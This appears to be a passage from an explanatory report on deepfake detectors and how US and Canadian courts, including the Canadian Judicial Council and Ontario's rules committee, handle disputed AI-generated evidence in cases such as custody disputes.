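The results for general-purpose models support Grossman's argument best. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60 percent of the fakes in Yu and colleagues' collection and wrongly flagged only 1.6 percent of the genuine photographs. In the earlier example of a court with 50 fakes among 1,000 photographs, those rates would produce about 45 flags, 30 of them correct. With d3, only about one flag in ten would be correct. A tool as accurate as Gemini was here would be worth having even though it would miss 20 fakes, as long as judges treated a flag as a reason to investigate and did not treat a pass as proof that a picture is genuine.

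Gemini would probably not do as well on family court exhibits. The test pictures had circulated publicly, and the models could sometimes use information about the events shown. Kimi K3, for example, flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. With a photo of a stranger's kitchen, a model would have no such information to draw on. On SLED-1400, a set of pictures of everyday objects and scenes, the older Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash caught only 7 and 14 percent of the fakes from the hardest generator. Gemini is also a closed commercial product, which would not fit the network's promise of open code.

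Pairing a general-purpose model with a specialised detector does not reliably improve accuracy either. Yu and colleagues tested 80 such pairs, counting a picture as fake if at least one of the two flagged it. Only 35 pairs were more accurate than the general-purpose model alone, averaged over genuine and fake pictures, because the second detector also added false alarms.

For photographs, the evidence supports a weaker version of Grossman's reply. A partial tool could help if it rarely flags genuine pictures, but nobody has yet shown that an open tool can do this on court-style exhibits while catching a useful share of the fakes. The network could learn a lot by running current general-purpose models, including open ones, on its own image corpus.

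Much of the family court material Grossman describes is video and sound, but the network has not published any tests on video. Nvidia's new detector for AI-generated video does not rely on watermarks, but the EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version.

### Plans for the second year

In March 2026, Grossman told Wilbur that the team planned hackathons and contests in which outsiders would try to "break it" by getting forged material past the tool. Neither CIFAR's page about the network nor The Canadian Press' October article mentions that any have taken place. Unlike the published benchmarks, a contest would test the tool against people who could keep changing a fake until it passed, as a forger could with a free tool. The organisers would also need to include plenty of genuine files, especially compressed and forwarded ones, to measure false positives.

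The team is still working on the tool and will seek input from law enforcement and policymakers in the next phase. Grossman said the team had become "more modest" about the idea that one tool could be the answer. She now expects law, regulation and public education to be part of the solution, and suggested that lawmakers may need to ban the creation of some kinds of content.

The two-year grant would end in late 2027 if counted from its announcement, and neither CIFAR's page nor the October article names a funder after that.

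## What guidance have judges and lawyers received, and what part did the network play?

The Canadian Judicial Council gave judges guidance on deepfake evidence in October 2026, and Ontario is preparing court rules on the subject. Both use a distinction that Grossman drew with Paul Grimm, a former US federal judge, before CIFAR announced the network. CIFAR does not credit the network with contributing to either.

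### What the parties disagree about

Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, sort AI evidence by what is in dispute. With acknowledged AI evidence, the parties agree that an AI system produced the item but disagree about how good the system is. For example, one side might offer security footage sharpened by software, and the other might argue that the software invented the number on a licence plate. With unacknowledged AI evidence, the parties dispute whether the item is a true record or an AI fabrication.

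Judges can handle acknowledged AI evidence much as they handle other scientific evidence. American courts ask whether the method has been tested, how often it errs and whether specialists accept it. Grossman and Grimm want AI output to be valid (correct) and the system to be reliable (consistent in its results). They give the example of a broken watch, which is right twice a day but can't be relied on. Corroboration also helps. According to the International Bar Association, Quebec's access-to-information commission admitted some AI-generated documents in 2025 partly because source documents corroborated them.

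Those questions give a court little help with unacknowledged evidence. The party offering the item denies that AI played any part, so the court has no system to test and has to work out where the item came from.

### A disputed recording in family court

Family recordings like those Grossman described to Wilbur can become unacknowledged AI evidence. ComplexDiscovery's *Courts at the Crossroads* mentions a British custody case with fabricated audio of a parent making threats. In another custody dispute, a father might offer a recording of the mother screaming at the children, and she might say he cloned her voice from videos she had posted online.

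Grossman and Grimm apply the US federal rules of evidence to a similar dispute over a threatening voicemail. The father would first need enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it more likely than not that the voice is the mother's. His own testimony that he recognises it can suffice. This is weak protection against a clone, because a good clone sounds right even to people who know the voice well.

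The mother then has to answer. She could say that anyone can fake a recording nowadays, but that is true of every recording. If she could afford a forensic expert, and the expert found traces of voice-cloning software, the court would have evidence to weigh. When each side has offered enough evidence for a jury to believe its account, the judge normally lets the jury hear the recording and decide whether it is genuine.

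Grossman and Grimm call this a "catch 22" because jurors must listen to the recording to decide whether to ignore it, and afterwards they may not be able to. ComplexDiscovery describes an experiment in which people who had seen a fabricated video later remembered witnessing the event themselves.

A family court judge usually sits without a jury, so the same person decides whether the recording is genuine and who gets custody. The judge will normally have to listen to the recording, and may find it as hard to forget as a jury would.

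The judge can ask for more than the recording, though. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of the paper, American judges can already compel a party to hand over metadata and records about an AI system, require expert testimony, protect trade secrets while an expert examines the software, and rule on disputed evidence before the trial starts. In the custody case, the cheapest useful order is probably for the original file and its metadata. If the file's date and time fall in the middle of the mother's shift at work, she can rebut the recording at no cost. A matching date proves much less, because people can edit metadata.

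### The American rule proposals

Grossman and Grimm proposed two changes to the federal rules. The change for acknowledged AI evidence is modest. An existing rule lets a party authenticate an item by showing that the process that produced it gives an accurate result. They would replace "accurate" with "valid and reliable". They would also require a party using this rule for AI output to describe the software and its training data and show that they worked properly in the case at hand.

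Their proposal for unacknowledged evidence, Rule 901(c), would change more. The mother would need more than a bare accusation. She would have to show that a jury could reasonably find that someone had used AI to fabricate or alter the recording. If she succeeded, the father would have to show that the recording's probative value, its worth as proof, outweighs its prejudicial effect on her. Under the existing Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence only if the danger of unfair prejudice *substantially* outweighs its value. The proposal would therefore make close calls favour the challenger instead of the party offering the evidence.

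The US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to go ahead with either proposal as drafted. In October 2024, Daniel Capra, a law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, outlined an alternative. He kept the condition that the challenger must meet but dropped the balancing test. Instead, the party offering the item would have to convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Capra acknowledged the objection that judges would be deciding a question the rules otherwise leave to juries, but he thought the difficulty of detecting deepfakes might justify it. Grossman and Grimm call his version a step forward that may not go far enough.

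The two versions can lead to different rulings. If a judge thinks a shocking recording is 60 percent likely to be genuine, Capra's rule would admit it, while Grossman and Grimm's could still exclude it because of its effect on a jury. Capra's test seems to fit a custody case before a judge alone better, since the judge has to decide whether the recording is genuine anyway.

Both versions depend on what counts as enough evidence of fakery, and a detector's warning is an obvious candidate. But detectors flag many genuine photographs, so if judges accepted a warning as enough, many people with genuine photographs would face the heavier burden. A free detector would also let parties raise the challenge at almost no expense.

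One argument for leaving the rules alone is that a new federal rule can take four years or more, and the technology will have changed by then. Grossman and Grimm accept that this is a good reason for evidence rules to be mostly technology-neutral. They concede that judges and lawyers could probably manage with the existing rules, but think clearer ones would help considerably.

On 8 November 2024, the committee decided to develop a rule on AI evidence and to look more closely at a deepfake rule that it could adopt later. Draft Rule 707, which it was already considering, would hold machine output to the standard for expert testimony. That would help with evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated but would do little for the mother. The committee had not adopted a deepfake rule when Grossman and Grimm published their paper in 2025.

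The distinction has spread more widely than the proposed rules. The National Center for State Courts, an American organisation, uses it in *AI-generated evidence*, which offers judges a webinar and bench cards (short reference sheets for use during a hearing).

### How Canadian courts authenticate a recording

Under section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act, the party offering an electronic document must authenticate it, and similar principles apply in civil cases across Canada. The International Bar Association says this standard is not onerous, but a judge who admits a document must still decide how reliable it is and how much weight it deserves.

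Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*, reports that courts also presume electronic evidence to be authentic and accurate if the system that stored it was working properly at the time. Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in e-discovery, told Mach that many deepfakes could easily meet that standard. The custody recording could have met it even if the father had played a cloned voice through a speaker and recorded it on his phone, because the phone would have worked properly and nobody would have touched the file since.

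In *R. v. Aslami* (2021), Justice Nordheimer of the Ontario Court of Appeal wrote that certain digital evidence may need an expert to authenticate it, because there are "too many ways" to make such evidence look like something it is not. Using an expert is more practical in a serious criminal trial than in family court.

*R. v. Medow*, the body camera case, tests the opposite problem, a claim that genuine footage is fake. The Canadian Technology Law Association's *That’s not me, that’s a deepfake!* (2026) gives the facts. A man confronted a police officer who had stopped a motorist, and prosecutors charged the man with impersonating a police officer, obstruction and assault causing bodily harm, among other offences. The officer's body camera and car camera recorded the whole encounter. The accused suggested that someone had altered the footage as part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

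Justice Brock Jones rejected the claim but warned that, as fakes improve, courts must not let the authentication hearing be "rendered meaningless". The two cameras probably made this case easier than most, because a forger would have had to change both recordings and keep them consistent. A single phone recording cannot be checked this way.

The lawyer Kyla Lee describes another Ontario decision from 2025, *R. v. Cheng*, in which the court agreed that possible manipulation is a reason to consider carefully how much weight electronic exhibits deserve. The two decisions are compatible because a judge can require evidence before treating an exhibit as fake and still give it less weight if nobody can account for its history.

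### What the Canadian Judicial Council tells judges

The Council's guidance refers to both cases. According to Lee, its purpose is to explain how existing evidence law applies now that convincing fakes are easy to make, and it does not bind judges or create new law. The Council published it alongside a second edition of its guidelines on judges' own use of AI. Mach reports that the evidence guidance comes with checklists. The guidance covers acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence and adds a third category, indirect AI evidence, for documents such as affidavits that a person prepared with AI. Whoever signs an affidavit remains responsible for it and should be able to separate what they know from what the software wrote.

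The Council asks judges to treat authentication, reliability and weight as separate questions. It also distinguishes between a file and what the file shows. Logs and metadata may establish that nobody changed a recording after it was saved, but not that the event happened. This distinction covers the case of the father who records a cloned voice on a working phone. The Council also says that routine use of a system does not prove authenticity.

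Judges should also ask who is vouching for the recording. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" has shown only that they have a file. An item that no witness can vouch for may still be admissible, but it may get less weight. In the custody case, the father's account of when and where he made the recording would matter more than his opinion that the voice is the mother's, and her lawyer could cross-examine him on that account.

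The Council points to existing powers for dealing with people who knowingly submit fabricated evidence, including sanctions, contempt of court and charges of perjury or obstruction. It cites *Mendones*, where the judge relied on visual inspection, but cautions other judges against doing the same because the flaws that expose a fake today may disappear.

Lee takes the guidance to mean that "it could be fake" is not a defence by itself, and that a challenge needs support such as unexplained edits, gaps in the file's history, a missing original or a motive to fabricate. A parent without a lawyer can point to most of these without paying anyone, but motive is a weak sign in a custody dispute because both parents may have one.

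The Council's advice on detectors matters most for the network. The Council considers current commercial detectors useful for screening but not reliable enough to decide whether something is real, especially with high-quality video. A party who relies on one should have an expert explain its method and error rates. If judges apply the same advice to a free tool, the mother could use its warning to decide whether to ask for the original file, but she would still have to pay for an expert to put the score in evidence. That would limit the harm from false positives.

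### Do the rules need to change?

Emily Hazlett, a litigator at the law firm Blake, Cassels & Graydon, told Mach that the risk is developing much faster than the case law. Canada has no reported civil ruling on the attempted use of deepfake evidence, and the criminal cases have mostly involved people calling real evidence fake. She warns against taking "false comfort" from this. Friedman thinks the law no longer fits what technology can do. Grossman agrees that Canada's evidence laws will need an overhaul, according to *When Evidence Can Be Deepfaked, How Do Courts Decide What’s Real?* (Besner, 2026).

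*Medow* suggests that existing law can deal with an unsupported claim that evidence is fake. No reported Canadian civil case has tested whether it can deal with a convincing fake. The Council's guidance should help judges ask better questions, but it cannot change the presumption about working storage systems that worries Friedman.

Ontario plans to go further in civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee consulted lawyers in 2025, amended its draft substantially and sent it to the attorney general. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, expected revised text in November 2026.

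For acknowledged AI evidence, a judge could require the party to identify the AI system, its training data and the prompts, and to show that the results are valid and reliable. Lauwers wants prompts scrutinized because their wording can slant the answer. For example, asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with colleagues' productivity gives a different result from asking about the employee's lack of productivity. The draft would not force parties to disclose their prompts, which may reveal legal strategy, but a judge could refuse to admit the evidence without them.

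For unacknowledged evidence, the draft contains a presumption of inadmissibility, but it applies only after a court finds that an item is undisclosed AI content. By then the court has already decided the difficult question of whether the item is AI-generated. Grossman and Grimm's proposal would shift the burden earlier, as soon as there was reasonable evidence of fakery. Under the draft, the mother would still have to persuade the court that the recording was fake. Ontario's family and small claims courts also have their own procedural rules, so the change might not reach the courts where Grossman expects a simple tool to help most.

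### What came from the network

The Council and the Ontario committee both use the same terms as Grossman and Grimm, which suggests that Grossman's ideas have had some influence. But Grossman and Grimm published those terms months before CIFAR announced the network, so the terms did not come from the network. The Council's first AI guidelines, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), came out even earlier, 14 months before the announcement. Eltis co-wrote them, but that does not show that she or the network worked on the 2026 documents.

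CIFAR's page about the network lists no workshops, judicial training or submissions to rule-makers or parliamentary committees. The page is only a short description, so members may have done such work without CIFAR mentioning it there. The network plans to work with judges and lawyers as part of designing the tool.

In interviews about the network, Grossman has advised lawyers to be skeptical without becoming cynical. She told Wilbur in March 2026 that they should check recordings and documents before relying on them, including those from their own clients, because anyone can now fake a receipt. Her advice is sensible, but much less specific than the Council's checklists.

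Burkell is also working on guidance in a separate project with Amy Salyzyn, a University of Ottawa law professor who is not on CIFAR's list of network members. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a federal agency, funds the project through a grant to Salyzyn, with Burkell as co-applicant. According to the University of Ottawa, part of the project concerns AI tools that help people write court documents. The researchers plan a public guide that assesses these tools, and they want to determine what meaningful human oversight would involve.

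The rest of the project is closer to the network's subject. Salyzyn and Burkell will examine the limits of detectors and watermarks and study how AI-generated material affects perception, memory and decisions in legal settings. That research could help show whether a judge who has heard a fake recording can disregard it. They also plan briefing notes for regulators, plain-language resources and webinars.
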